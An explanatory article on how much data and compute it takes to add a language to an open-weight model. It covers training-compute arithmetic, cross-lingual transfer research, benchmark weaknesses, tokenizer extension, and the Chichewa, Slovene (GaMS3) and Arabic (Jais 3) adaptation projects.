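# How Little Data and Compute It Takes to Add a Language to an Open Model

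## What does it mean to add a language to an open model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), which are numbers, usually billions of them, that set how strongly each unit of a neural network acts on the next. Training adjusts the weights, which are then stored in a file. Some developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish it. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download and train further, whatever its licence permits. According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, more than half of the foundation models on the market in 2025 had downloadable weights.

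Adding a language to an open model means taking a model that handles the language badly and training it further until it does better. These models handle some languages much better than others. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but fewer than 100 have enough digital text to shape a model's training, according to *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by over 100 independent experts, lists weaker performance in languages with little digital presence among the accepted limits of current systems.

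### Training in stages

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each position in an enormous quantity of text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. For leading models this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. The pretrained model can continue a text but hasn't been trained to answer requests. Instruction tuning trains it to do so, using example requests paired with good answers.

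Continued pretraining resumes next-token training from the published weights on new text, here mostly in the target language. It requires the weights, a body of text and some chips. Instruction tuning requires the same, with example dialogues in place of raw text. Neither requires the developer's original data or cooperation, so outsiders can do both, and the developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Customers who use a closed model through a web interface can send it requests but cannot retrain it unless the company sells that as a service.

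Zamir and colleagues carried out both steps for Māori and for Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi. They used Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, as their base model, which is the existing model that an adaptation starts from.

### Counting the computation

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one addition or one multiplication. A short rule gives the total:

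training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the figure of 6 FLOP per weight per token from the matrix multiplications that make up most of a network's computation. In the forward pass, each weight multiplies one incoming number and the network adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards from the prediction error. At each layer, it computes how the error changes with the weights, which shows how to adjust them, and how the error changes with the layer's inputs, which the earlier layers need for the same calculation. Each of these two steps takes as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), counted the model's training compute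 this way.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that tracks AI training, adds two refinements. Text counts each time the model goes through it. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its weights, and only those active weights count.

The mid-sized Chichewa model of Zamir and colleagues has about 4 billion parameters. They trained it for four passes over 433 million tokens of Chichewa and English text, so the rule gives 6 × 4 billion × 433 million × 4, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an official example of a 3.8-billion-parameter model whose full training used 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the rule. That full training took about 1,800 times as much compute for a model of nearly the same size, almost entirely because it processed more tokens.

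The rule gives slightly low estimates because it ignores attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the passage. According to the textbook, attention adds a fraction of roughly T ÷ 8D, where T is the length of the passage in tokens and D is the width of the network. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, where both are 4,096, that is one eighth. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 12% above the rule for that model and 20% above it for the 70-billion-parameter version. Errors of that size matter little when comparing quantities that differ a thousandfold.

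### What counts as "added"

People who report adding a language to a model may mean different things. The model may understand text well enough to answer questions about a paragraph, for instance. It may translate from the language or into it. It may write fluently without a source text, or follow instructions in the language. It may also know the culture, including the people, places, laws and habits that speakers take for granted. Success at one of these doesn't show that the model can do the others.

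The Chichewa results show how far they can diverge. The table gives scores for three sizes of Gemma 3 before and after continued pretraining. Reading is the percentage correct on Belebele, a four-option comprehension test where guessing scores 25%. The translation columns use chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model size (Zamir and colleagues) | Reading | Chichewa to English | English to Chichewa |
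|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 28.1 → 26.0 | 24.2 → 38.2 | 12.9 → 40.5 |
| 4 billion | 38.2 → 45.4 | 40.4 → 48.0 | 23.2 → 48.7 |
| 12 billion | 59.6 → 61.0 | 48.9 → 51.1 | 41.1 → 49.5 |

The smallest model tripled its score for translating into Chichewa, but its reading score stayed at chance, so nobody could have inferred the reading score from the translation score. The low reading score does not prove that the model cannot process Chichewa, because a model that small may fail such a test in any language.

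Before adaptation, all three sizes also translated better from Chichewa than into it. Scores for output in two different languages are not strictly comparable, but other evidence points the same way. *BLOOM+1* (Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) cites Alexandre Berard's work on translation systems, which found that a new language is harder to learn as the output than as the input. A model has to get every ending and particle right to write a sentence, but it can often get the gist of one from a few familiar words.

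Instruction-following is also a separate ability, and further training can damage it. After Yong and colleagues trained one instruction-tuned model on raw German text, its score on a German reasoning test fell to chance.

The best evidence on cultural knowledge comes from languages that models already handle fairly well. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages. It compared their scores on a translated version of MMLU, a large English multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, with their scores on locally written tests. Model rankings on the translated exam were similar to those on native exams covering shared school subjects, with a rank correlation as high as 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.51 for a test of facts about Swedish people and events. The translated score did not significantly help predict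 scores on that test once the analysis controlled for model size and general proficiency in Swedish. The Swedish facts test was also the only one with open-ended answers, so its format may explain some of the gap.

### The measures and their weaknesses

Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, means little without the score that guessing would earn, which is 25% with four options, 33% with three and 50% with two. An average across tests can hide how close a model is to guessing. The unadapted 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averages 32 across the Chichewa tests, but a program that guessed at every multiple-choice question and scored zero on mathematics and translation would average about 28.

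Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each token in the text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Measuring it requires only held-out text, not test questions, which makes it attractive for small languages. But perplexity depends on the tokenizer, so scores from models with different tokenizers can't be compared directly, and Yong and colleagues found that lower perplexity did not reliably lead to better results on tasks.

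BLEU scores a translation by counting how many of its one- to four-word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. chrF++ compares short runs of characters as well as words and word pairs, so a word with the right stem but the wrong prefix earns partial credit. This suits languages like Chichewa, which express much of their grammar within single words. Partial credit also means that a poor translation can score well above zero. The smallest Gemma 3, before adaptation, scored 12.9 chrF++ when translating into Chichewa but only 0.4 BLEU, so almost none of its phrases matched the reference.

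Both measures score a translation by its similarity to a single reference translation, which can itself be poor. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) examined four languages in FLORES+, the successor to the translation set that Zamir and colleagues used. Human assessors found that many translations fell below the set's stated 90% quality standard. Just copying names from the source text was enough to get a non-trivial BLEU score.

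Neither measure works for open-ended writing, where there is no single right answer, so many researchers have a strong model judge which of two responses is better. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that leading judges agree with people more than 80% of the time in English. It also lists known biases towards longer answers, answers in a certain position and the judge's own output. Judges are less reliable in other languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested whether five models' verdicts stayed the same across 25 languages. Agreement between languages averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and was especially poor for languages with little text. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

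Zamir and colleagues used GPT-5-chat as a judge and found their 12-billion-parameter models on par with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The judge compared both responses with a reference answer and chose the closer one. Having a reference makes judging easier, but a win shows that a response had the right content and is only weak evidence that a Malawian reader would find its Chichewa natural.

### Tests that began in English

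Writing a test in a small language takes speakers, time and money, so researchers often machine-translate an English one instead. But *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 61% of multilingual benchmarks used original text rather than translations, though mostly in well-resourced languages. For Chichewa and Māori, Zamir and colleagues found only two existing tests among the standard sets. They commissioned a professional translation of a third and machine-translated ten more.

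Machine translation can severely damage a test. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) had three specialists in Icelandic check samples from Icelandic tests. They found no valid example among 250 items from a machine-translated commonsense test, HellaSwag. Fewer than 10% of the items from Icelandic MMLU passed, though that sample had only 28 items and the raters often disagreed. A commonsense test translated and localised by people had no severely flawed items. Even Belebele, whose makers say they used no machine translation, had an item whose correct answer, the country Turkey, appeared as the Icelandic word for the bird. Icelandic has an unusually strong web presence for its number of speakers, so machine translation into Chichewa is unlikely to be better.

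*MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, offers evidence on the other side. When it replaced human translations with machine ones, every model's average score fell, but the ranking of models barely changed (a correlation of 0.97). Machine translation should therefore affect the measured gain from adaptation less than it affects the score itself.

That is less reassuring when the training text is also machine-translated. Translated prose tends to be simpler and closer to English than what native writers produce, and *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a model trained on it can do well on a translated test because it has learned the same quirks. Half of the Chichewa text that Zamir and colleagues used for continued pretraining was machine-translated from English. Their 4-billion-parameter model gained 9 points or more on eight of nine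 machine-translated tests, but only 4.5 on the professionally translated exam and 7 on Belebele. The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so these results are a reason for caution but don't show that shared quirks caused the larger gains.

### How new is a "new" language?

Adding a language to an open model usually means improving an ability the model already has. Most current open models have been trained on text in many languages, whether or not their developers advertise support for them. Zamir and colleagues deliberately chose a base model with some "preliminary knowledge" of the target language. As the table shows, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered 60% of the Chichewa reading questions correctly before they trained it.

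BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, was by contrast trained on 46 chosen natural languages, a list that leaves out languages as large as Korean and Russian. Yong and colleagues explain that its developers included a language only if they had enough licensed text and people who could check it by hand. Because the list is public, researchers can pick a language outside it and start from close to zero. Even so, Yong and colleagues say only that BLOOM had "not intentionally seen" Russian, since stray passages in other languages get into almost any large corpus. A corpus that was large enough to improve Gemma 3's Chichewa may therefore be far too small for a language that barely appears in the base model's training data.

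## Why can a model learn a new language from so little text?

A model can learn a new language from little text partly because few languages are wholly new to a base model, and partly because of cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language improves performance in another. A model trained on a great deal of English text has learned that effects follow causes, that a question calls for an answer and that Lilongwe is in Malawi, none of which is specific to English. If the model stores this knowledge in a form that several languages share, Chichewa text has to supply little more than the words and grammar of Chichewa, and a much smaller corpus may be enough for that.

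The design of these networks allows such sharing. The first layer looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of further layers, the body of the network, transforms those lists, and a final step turns the result into a probability for each possible next token. Because only the first layer and the final step deal with particular tokens, the body can in principle do the same work for a Chichewa sentence as for an English one, provided the Chichewa embeddings suit it.

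### New words under a frozen body

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, tested that idea. They used no shared vocabulary, such as numbers and web addresses, and did not train on all the languages together, though many researchers then believed that models needed both to transfer skills between languages. They trained a version of BERT, an early language model that fills in hidden words, on English Wikipedia. They then froze the body, so that further training could not change it, and trained a new embedding table on Wikipedia in a second language. Next they put the English table back and taught the model a task from English examples. They then swapped in the second table and tested the task in the second language, although no text in that language had changed the body.

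XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The basic version averaged 67.8% across 15 languages, where random guessing would score 33%. Models trained on English and the second language together from the start averaged 71.1%. Learning separate word-position settings for the second language and adding random noise during the task training raised the basic version's average to 70.0%, closing most of the gap.

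In XQuAD, a harder test, the model must find the answer to a question within a paragraph. The basic version scored 61.1 out of 100, against 67.0 for joint training. Adding adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones, raised its score to 66.8, so new embeddings alone were not enough to transfer everything. Grammar also transferred less well than meaning. When Artetxe and colleagues trained models in other languages and moved them to English, the models roughly matched an English model on a test of word senses but fell well short on grammatical tests such as subject–verb agreement.

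The experiment shows that a body trained on English can work for other languages, but the new tables were trained on whole Wikipedias, so it doesn't show that a little text is enough.

Continued pretraining usually changes the body too. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Monolingual Models* (2021), researchers took models trained in four other languages and continued their pretraining in English. On GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, all four beat a model trained on English from scratch. This is direct evidence that learning one language gives a model a head start on the next, but it is little evidence about small corpora, because English text is plentiful.

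Yong and colleagues tested whether adaptation connects a new language to the old ones. They compared an adapted BLOOM's internal representations of Russian sentences with the original BLOOM's representations of English sentences, and measured how often this identified a sentence's translation. It rarely did before adaptation, but did far more often afterwards. Larger models did better with adapters, but with continued pretraining the smallest model (560 million parameters) did best and the larger ones did much worse. Yong and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to store Russian separately from English, and that training on a small corpus does little to make it reuse what it has already learned. If they are right, transfer depends on the training method as well as the base model.

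### Foreign text in "English" corpora

Some of what looks like transfer comes from earlier exposure, because models described as English-only have often trained on plenty of text in other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier on each line of six common English training corpora and estimated that each corpus held between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. Corpora gathered from the web had the most, including C4, even though its makers had filtered it to remove other languages. They also read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Most did contain foreign text, sometimes next to its English translation, though in a corpus of stories more than a quarter were just unusual English.

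Non-English text made up only 0.78% of the training data of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and no single foreign language exceeded 0.15%. Yet this text seems to matter. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested how well English models could support the labelling of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in some 50 languages. For the larger RoBERTa, accuracy correlated at 0.67 with the amount of training text in the language, but only at −0.30 with the language's grammatical distance from English. For the standard BERT, the two correlations were about equally weak, at 0.34 and −0.33. Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain any model on purely English text, so these figures don't show how much ability would remain without the foreign text.

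The same doubt applies to current models. In *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which they class as a monolingual English model. It scored 35.4 BLEU when translating German into English, while two multilingual models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, scored 35.4 and 36.9. On Chinese it scored one point below Gemma. But it scored only 2.4 on Guarani, an indigenous language of South America, and 2.0 on Jinghpaw, spoken mainly in northern Myanmar. Non-English text in the training data is the most likely reason for the German and Chinese results, although Sakajo and colleagues did not search the data for it.

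However, stray text is a poor explanation for the frozen-body experiment. Wikipedia was among the cleaner corpora that Blevins and Zettlemoyer examined, and any foreign fragments in it reached the body through the English embedding table, which the test then replaced. So both explanations hold, and how much each contributes varies by model and language. Prior exposure may account for much of the learning in German, while transfer has to account for more of it in a language with almost no presence on the web.

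### Features that several languages share

Interpretability researchers study what the parts of a trained network do, so they can look for the shared storage directly. They often work with features, patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or grammatical role.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They scored each feature by how evenly often it was active across the languages, from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1 for a feature equally active in all five. Scores were low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The pattern also appeared in a model trained on no English, so languages can share features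 in the middle layers without relying on English. The pattern was missing from models with only four layers. Harrasse and colleagues could switch the language of the answer by suppressing a few language-specific features near the output and activating others.

They also traced why the models did worse in some languages. Part of the problem was in the middle layers, where the shared features were more weakly grouped, but much of it was in the first and last layers. The features that produce words in the weaker language were weak. Even a balanced tokenizer split Arabic words into small fragments, and the first few layers were taken up with reassembling them. Further training strengthened the weak features and their links to the rest. This roughly fits the idea that adaptation connects new words to existing knowledge, though these models had about 178 million parameters and had learned all their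 languages together.

Anthropic also reports evidence that its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku has a conceptual space shared between languages. In one test, which The Decoder describes, researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same internal concept became active before the model produced the word in the language of the request.

Other work finds much less sharing, especially across scripts. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted Hindi and other languages into the Latin alphabet and compared which units of the network responded. The overlap, measured as the number of units active for both versions divided by the number active for either, was typically below 0.3 between a language's own script and its romanised form, and near zero between the romanised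 form and English. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed the active units far less than changing the script did.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) found nearly the opposite in Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The two versions of a sentence share no tokens, but their features overlapped by 0.58 on the same measure, compared with 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts. Rewording a sentence changed the features slightly more than changing its script did. Overlap rose with model size, from 0.50 at 270 million parameters to 0.65 at 27 billion.

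The two results are compatible because they come from different parts of the network. Verma and colleagues examined only units that respond selectively to particular languages, which unsurprisingly follow spelling, while Karne counted all the active features. Serbian is also an easy case, since both of its scripts are common in ordinary text, whereas most people don't write Hindi the way a machine romanises it. And Karne used only 30 sets of sentences. A new script probably does make processing harder near the model's input and output, but the model can still use the layers in between for that language.

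Sakajo and colleagues warn that a common measure of how much a model shares between languages can mislead. It averages the representations of all the tokens in a sentence and compares the average with that of the English translation. By this measure, every language they tried in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B looked well aligned with English, with similarities near 0.9 (where 1 is identical) in the middle layers. This included Jinghpaw, which Gemma could hardly translate from (1.2 BLEU). They therefore added a second measure, linking each sentence's tokens into a tree based on how close their representations were, then counting the edits needed to turn one language's tree into another's. By this second measure, German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian were all close to English despite their different scripts and grammars, while Guarani, Jinghpaw and Aranese were further away. Aranese, a Romance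 variety from the Pyrenees, was the closest of those three and by far the easiest to translate.

The same study compared a Qwen3 model before and after continued pretraining on Japanese. The trees for Japanese sentences changed, but the distance between Japanese and English stayed about the same. This fits the idea that adaptation changes how the model represents the target language but not the overall arrangement of languages. However, Qwen3 already handled Japanese well, so a language like Jinghpaw, which starts outside the cluster, would be a more informative case.

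### What is other-language text worth?

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) tried to measure transfer in tokens. They did 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, on a web corpus covering more than 400 languages. They trained some models on one language, some on two and some on many. They judged the models by loss on held-out text in 48 languages. Loss is essentially the logarithm of perplexity, and they used a version that can be compared across languages even though the tokenizer splits them differently.

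Their formula predicts loss from the number of parameters, N, and a quantity they call effective data, D:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because real text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, at rates that the researchers estimated from the runs. The best-known earlier formula, called Chinchilla, simply counts tokens. Later researchers added either a discount for repeated text or an allowance for the share of the mixture that comes from the target's language family. Longpre and colleagues account for repetition and for help from individual languages at once, by building up D from several sources:

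D = S(target language) + τ₁ S(language 1) + τ₂ S(language 2) + τ₃ S(language 3) + τₒ S(all other text)

The first term counts text in the target language at full weight. The next three cover the languages that appear most often alongside it in the training mixtures, and each has its own weight, τ. If Spanish had a weight of 0.2 for Portuguese, a billion Spanish tokens would help Portuguese as much as 200 million Portuguese ones. The last term gives all remaining text a single weight.

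S is a discount for repetition, which matters for small languages because their text soon runs out. Let U be the number of different tokens available in a language and T the number the model processes, counting repeats. Up to one full pass, S equals T. Beyond that,

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(T/U − 1))) ÷ λ]

The constant λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Just after the first pass, a repeated token is worth almost as much as a new one, and its value then decays exponentially. For example, if λ were 0.5, four passes over 100 million tokens would count as about 255 million new tokens, and no number of passes could count as more than 300 million.

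The formula predicts loss better when it includes text in other languages, which is evidence of transfer. When Longpre and colleagues counted only target-language tokens, it explained 70% of the variation in loss across multilingual runs set aside for testing. When they included text in other languages, it explained 98%. For mixtures of languages unlike those used for fitting, adding the separate weights for particular languages raised the figure from 66% to 82%. It therefore matters which other languages the model learns, as well as how much text they contribute.

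### Which languages help which?

Longpre and colleagues measured transfer between languages in a 38 × 38 matrix of scores. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. They then trained a second model on an even mixture of the target and one other language, and recorded how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss. The score is 2 minus the ratio of that token count to 42 billion. The table shows some example values.

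| Transfer score | Total tokens the bilingual model needs | Target-language tokens among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 billion | 21 billion |
| 0 | 84 billion | 42 billion |
| −0.23 | 94 billion | 47 billion |
| −0.39 | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| −1 | 126 billion | 63 billion |

A score of 0 means the bilingual model needed as much target-language text as the model trained only on the target language, so the other language made no difference. A score of 1 means text in the other language was as useful as text in the target language. A negative score means the bilingual model needed more target-language text than the single-language model. This can happen because of interference, in which the two languages compete for the same fixed set of weights.

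English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main matrix, followed by French (16), Spanish (13) and, unexpectedly, Hebrew (11). Close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay, helped each other. Between less similar languages, help in one direction did not predict help in the other. Pairs that shared a script or a language family tended to score better. Script had the larger effect, with same-script pairs averaging −0.23 and different-script pairs averaging −0.39. Urdu and Pashto showed interference with every other language in the matrix.

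Even the same-script average is negative. Taken at face value, it means that a model that also learns a second language needs about 12% more target-language text. This interference shrank towards zero in larger models. In a separate analysis that let the model grow, Longpre and colleagues estimated that quadrupling the number of languages would require a model 1.4 times as large but 32% less text per language, so languages help each other on balance when the model is large enough.

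The scores for small languages are less certain than those for large ones. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 or 90 pairs directly (they give both figures), all among ten languages with plenty of text, such as English, Chinese and Hindi. They estimated the rest with a statistical model, using results from a different experiment in which they continued training a multilingual model on one language and measured how its loss changed in the others. The estimates explained 85% of the variation among the measured pairs, but nobody has checked them for languages like Urdu and Pashto. A multilingual model that trains on one language alone may also start to forget the rest, so poor estimated scores could partly reflect forgetting.

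A more basic reason for caution about applying the matrix to adaptation is that its scores describe joint training, in which two languages share an untrained network's capacity from the first step. Someone adapting an open model starts from weights that already encode English and much else, and wants to know how much less target-language text they need as a result. A language could interfere with English in joint training yet still benefit greatly from a trained English model. The baseline differs too, because a model trained on 42 billion tokens of a language has little left to learn from other languages, far less than one trained on a few hundred million. Longpre and colleagues also continued training from a multilingual model, which is closer to adaptation, and those runs had a clear early advantage over training from scratch.

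### Does the script matter or not?

Yong and colleagues studied later adaptation by adding eight languages to BLOOM, using up to 100,000 text samples for each. Average XNLI scores were almost the same whether or not a language's script was in BLOOM's original training data. Language family and word order also made little difference, but the amount of text mattered.

The difference in timing may explain part of the disagreement with Longpre and colleagues, but so may the difference in measures. Loss reflects every small error in predicting spelling and word endings, which is where an unfamiliar script should hurt most. XNLI questions have only three possible answers, and a model can often pick the right one without being able to spell. The adapted models also scored modestly on XNLI, which leaves little room for differences between groups of languages to show. Yong and colleagues warn that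 their findings may not extend to tasks that involve writing.

The tokenizers also differ. BLOOM's has about 250,000 entries and falls back on single bytes, so it can represent any script, though sometimes with longer sequences. The ATLAS tokenizer had 64,000 entries for more than 400 languages. Longpre and colleagues think that shared pieces of words are a main channel of transfer, and two languages with different scripts share few of them.

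BLOOM had also already learned 46 languages, while each score in the matrix measures how much a single language helps another. A model trained on that many languages may have learned something useful for almost any new one. An earlier study by two of the same researchers gives this some weak support. It used a version of BLOOM that covered only 13 languages, and the new language's family, word order and script did seem to matter. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, including how the models represented word positions.

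The BLOOM study also covered only eight languages. Of these, only German, Turkish and Guarani used a script that BLOOM had seen, and Guarani had just 30,000 sentences. A moderate effect of script could easily go undetected in such a small sample. Longpre and colleagues had results for hundreds of language pairs, though most were estimates. The BLOOM result is the better guide to adapting a broadly multilingual model for comprehension, because the study tested that directly. For writing in a new script, or for a base model with a narrow vocabulary, the script penalty in Longpre and colleagues' matrix is a reason to expect to need more text.

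Guarani was also the only language of the eight with very little text available anywhere, and adaptation improved its scores only in models with more than 3 billion parameters. Yong and colleagues attribute this to the small corpus.

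## How is a language added, step by step?

Someone adding a language has to decide which base model to start from, whether to change its tokenizer, which weights to update during continued pretraining, how much replay to mix in, and how to make the model follow instructions. Small projects skip some of these steps, but two projects from 2026 had enough text and chips to carry out almost all of them. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (Vreš, Arčon and colleagues, 2026) describes GaMS3, a Slovene model from the University of Ljubljana. The technical report *Jais 3* (2026) covers six Arabic models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and two partners.

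| Step | GaMS3 (Slovene) | Jais 3 (Arabic) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemma 3 12B, before instruction tuning | K2 Horizon, six sizes from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, after instruction tuning |
| Tokenizer | Kept | Kept |
| Continued pretraining | About 134 billion tokens in three stages | 201.5 billion tokens, then a final stage of 3.5 billion |
| Replay | English text, 28% of the main stage | K2 Horizon's own training data, 25% |
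| Instruction following | About 200,000 examples | 22.2 million examples, then reinforcement learning |

### Choosing the base model

Comparing candidate models takes little compute, because it only requires running them on a few tests. Vreš and colleagues picked Gemma 3 because its 27-billion-parameter version beat other multilingual models on Slovene benchmarks. They adapted the 12-billion-parameter version.

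A model's score before adaptation only imperfectly predicts its score afterwards. In *Exploring Design Choices for Building Language-Specific LLMs*, Tejaswi, Gupta and Choi (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, which had learned mostly from English, on about 200 million tokens of Hindi. Its score for translating English into Hindi rose from 8.2 to 28.2 on a version of BLEU that allows comparison between languages. That put it ahead of the unadapted BLOOM (21.3) and XGLM (18.1), two multilingual models of similar size, but behind Gemma 7B (32.3). Gemma 7B gained almost nothing from a similar recipe with half as much text. Phi-2, a small English model trained on carefully selected text, also improved very little, especially in Tamil.

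The Gemma result raises the possibility that a good enough base model needs no adaptation. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) tested this on Québec French in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* They trained nine models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 30 million tokens each, then scored them on picking the meaning of a regional expression from ten options. Training on formal text mainly helped the models that started out weak. CroissantLLM, a small French–English model, gained the most, rising from 27.5 to 35.7. Training on informal text, mostly from web forums, lowered the scores of eight of the nine models.

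A dialect is an unusual case, since all these models had already learned some standard French, and 30 million tokens is very little. With far more text, even a strong base model can improve. Arabic was already the second-largest of the 17 languages in K2 Horizon's multilingual data, yet the Jais 3 models score 9 to 35 points higher on average on Arabic tests than the models they started from. That gain comes from extensive instruction tuning as well as pretraining. The initial test should therefore show how much room for improvement there is, and a project with little text and a strong base model may reasonably stop after that test.

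### Checking the tokenizer

A tokenizer that suits a language badly splits words into many small pieces. Dividing the number of tokens in a sample text by the number of words shows how severe the splitting is. *Jais 3* reports an average of 1.86 tokens per Arabic word for its own tokenizer and 4.17 for cl100k, an older OpenAI tokenizer, so cl100k needs more than twice as many tokens for the same text.

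Training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so each pass over the same text would take 2.2 times as much compute with the second tokenizer. The model would also take more than twice as long to produce the same Arabic sentence, because it writes one token at a time. A training passage of 8,192 tokens, the length the Jais team used, would hold about 2,000 words instead of 4,400.

The Jais team could keep the existing tokenizer because K2 Horizon's developers had built it from a corpus that was about a quarter Arabic. Five of the six models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest has 64,256, to save memory on phones and similar devices, and needs 16% more tokens for the same training text.

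Other languages need far more tokens. *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs* (Yamaguchi, Villavicencio and Aletras, 2026) found that Burmese, Sinhala and Telugu sentences needed at least 6.8 times as many tokens as their English translations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

One remedy is to extend the vocabulary. Developers train a new tokenizer on target-language text, take the most frequent tokens that the old vocabulary lacks, and append them. Each new token needs a row in the embedding table and usually another in the output layer. In Llama 2 7B, each row holds 4,096 numbers, so 50,000 new tokens add about 410 million parameters (50,000 × 4,096 × 2) and make the model 6% larger.

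In tests by Tejaswi and colleagues, that extension cut the average length of Llama 2's Hindi translations from 155 tokens to 37. Most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand added tokens. Adding about 1,000 roughly halved the length of target-language text, and adding about 10,000 made it match the length of English text.

The new rows need starting values. Random numbers are the simplest choice, but the model then has to learn each token from nothing. A better method splits the new token with the old tokenizer and averages the embeddings of the pieces:

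E(new token) = [E(piece 1) + … + E(piece n)] ÷ n

With 10,000 new tokens and the same amount of Hindi training, a model scored 17.8 on translation into Hindi when the new tokens' embeddings started as random values, and 25.2 when they started as averages. A more elaborate method, which trains a separate set of embeddings to find related words, scored 24.3. Averaging takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to use anything more complicated.

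Extending the vocabulary makes the model worse at first, because it hasn't been trained on the new tokens. In the experiments by Tejaswi and colleagues, most models had surpassed their original scores after training on about 200 million tokens, but Gemma 7B, the strongest of them, had not.

Many languages have much less text than that. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 30,000 sentences per language, at most about 5 million tokens. They added 100 tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary and compared this model with one trained on the same sentences with the original tokenizer. Across translation and summarisation in ten languages, the model with the original tokenizer did better in 10 of 20 comparisons and worse in 4.

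The extension made the models faster. Llama 2 summarised Telugu text up to 4.6 times as fast, but was barely faster in German, which its tokenizer already handled well. Adding more than about 1,000 tokens made little further difference to speed, partly because the models had been trained on too few examples to use the new tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest adding 500 to 1,000 tokens for translation and 100 for summarisation. They recommend skipping the extension if speed doesn't matter.

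Their results with newer models support that advice. After 100 tokens were added to Gemma 2's vocabulary, its accuracy on Burmese reading questions fell from 67% to 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. With the original tokenizer, it fell only to 61%.

### Running continued pretraining

Both large projects split this step into stages. Vreš and colleagues began with 12.8 billion tokens of parallel English and Slovene text, often placing a paragraph next to its translation, to connect the two languages inside the model. Machine-translated Wikipedia made up 90% of this text. The main stage used 101 billion tokens, of which 49% were Slovene, 28% English and most of the rest Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian. The group had found in earlier work that these three languages, which are close to Slovene, help. The last stage used 20 billion tokens of higher-quality text in passages of up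 to 131,000 tokens to keep Gemma 3's ability to handle long documents.

The Jais team trained every model size on the same text in the main stage. Natural Arabic from the web and literature made up only 19% of it, because the supply was much smaller than the token budget. Translated and synthetic text made up 44%. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, stayed constant through the main stage. It then fell to a tenth of its peak during a short final stage on selected text, much of it in the form of conversations.

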